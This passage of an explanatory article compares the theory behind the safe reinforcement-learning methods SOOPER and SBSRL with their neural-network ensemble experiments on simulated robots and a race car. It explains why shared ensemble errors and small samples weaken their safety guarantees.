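The main experiments used the last of these methods, which the theory doesn't cover. This method is fast but can underestimate persistent errors. For example, if the brakes are weaker than the model predicts, they are weaker at every step. An error of 0.01 in the same direction at every step adds up to 1 over 100 steps, while independent errors of that size typically add up to only 0.1.

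For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks and required safety in all five. They tested this version on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. Its average cost stayed within the budget throughout, and it earned more reward than the safe baselines, including SOOPER. MBPO, a similar learner without pessimism about costs, exceeded the budget in some tasks. In the cart task, five networks were enough to stay within the budget, and larger ensembles stayed further below it but earned slightly less reward.

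The race-car test began with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs, with a cost budget of 15 that allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL improved on the initial policy and kept the average cost below the budget. A version that averaged the five networks' cost predictions, instead of requiring all five predictions to be safe, incurred higher costs during learning.

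The comparison shows that pessimism helped, but three runs provide little evidence about rare crashes. Even if none of the 225 episodes had included a serious crash, the crash rate could still be as high as 1.3% at 95% confidence. Both race-car experiments also relied on resets between episodes. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both name learning without resets as an open problem.

### What was proved and what was run

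The practical versions depart from the theory in several places.

| Method | The theorem requires | The experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | A model set that contains the true dynamics everywhere | The spread of a neural-network ensemble |
| SOOPER | A penalty weight λ from a formula | A chosen weight |
| SBSRL with Gaussian processes (Vignola and colleagues) | Enough fixed functions for a close match | 30 samples, mostly with new errors at every step |
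| SBSRL with Gaussian processes | Exact safety constraints with margin Δ_ζ | Fixed penalties for violations and a smaller margin |
| SBSRL with neural networks | The same as with Gaussian processes | Five networks |

Vignola and colleagues call their neural-network version an empirical heuristic and say the theorems don't apply to it. They similarly criticize ActSafe and methods like it for losing the guarantee by replacing the worst-case maximum with a heuristic.

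The ensemble is the weakest part of both methods because its members learn from the same data and can make the same mistake. If a car has driven only on dry ground, all five networks may predict good grip on a wet patch. Their predictions then differ little, so SOOPER adds almost no penalty and the manoeuvre passes SBSRL's safety check in all five models. Engineers can adjust the error bars to fit held-out data, but this can't reveal the problem if that data also comes from dry ground.

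Five models would be a small sample even if they shared no mistakes. Suppose the true dynamics were a sixth random draw from the same distribution, and someone chose a policy without looking at any of the six. The policy's true cost would exceed its cost under all five models with a probability of one in six. With 30 models, the probability would be one in 31. It can be higher if an agent searches for a policy that looks safe in these same models, because the policy it finds may exploit their errors.
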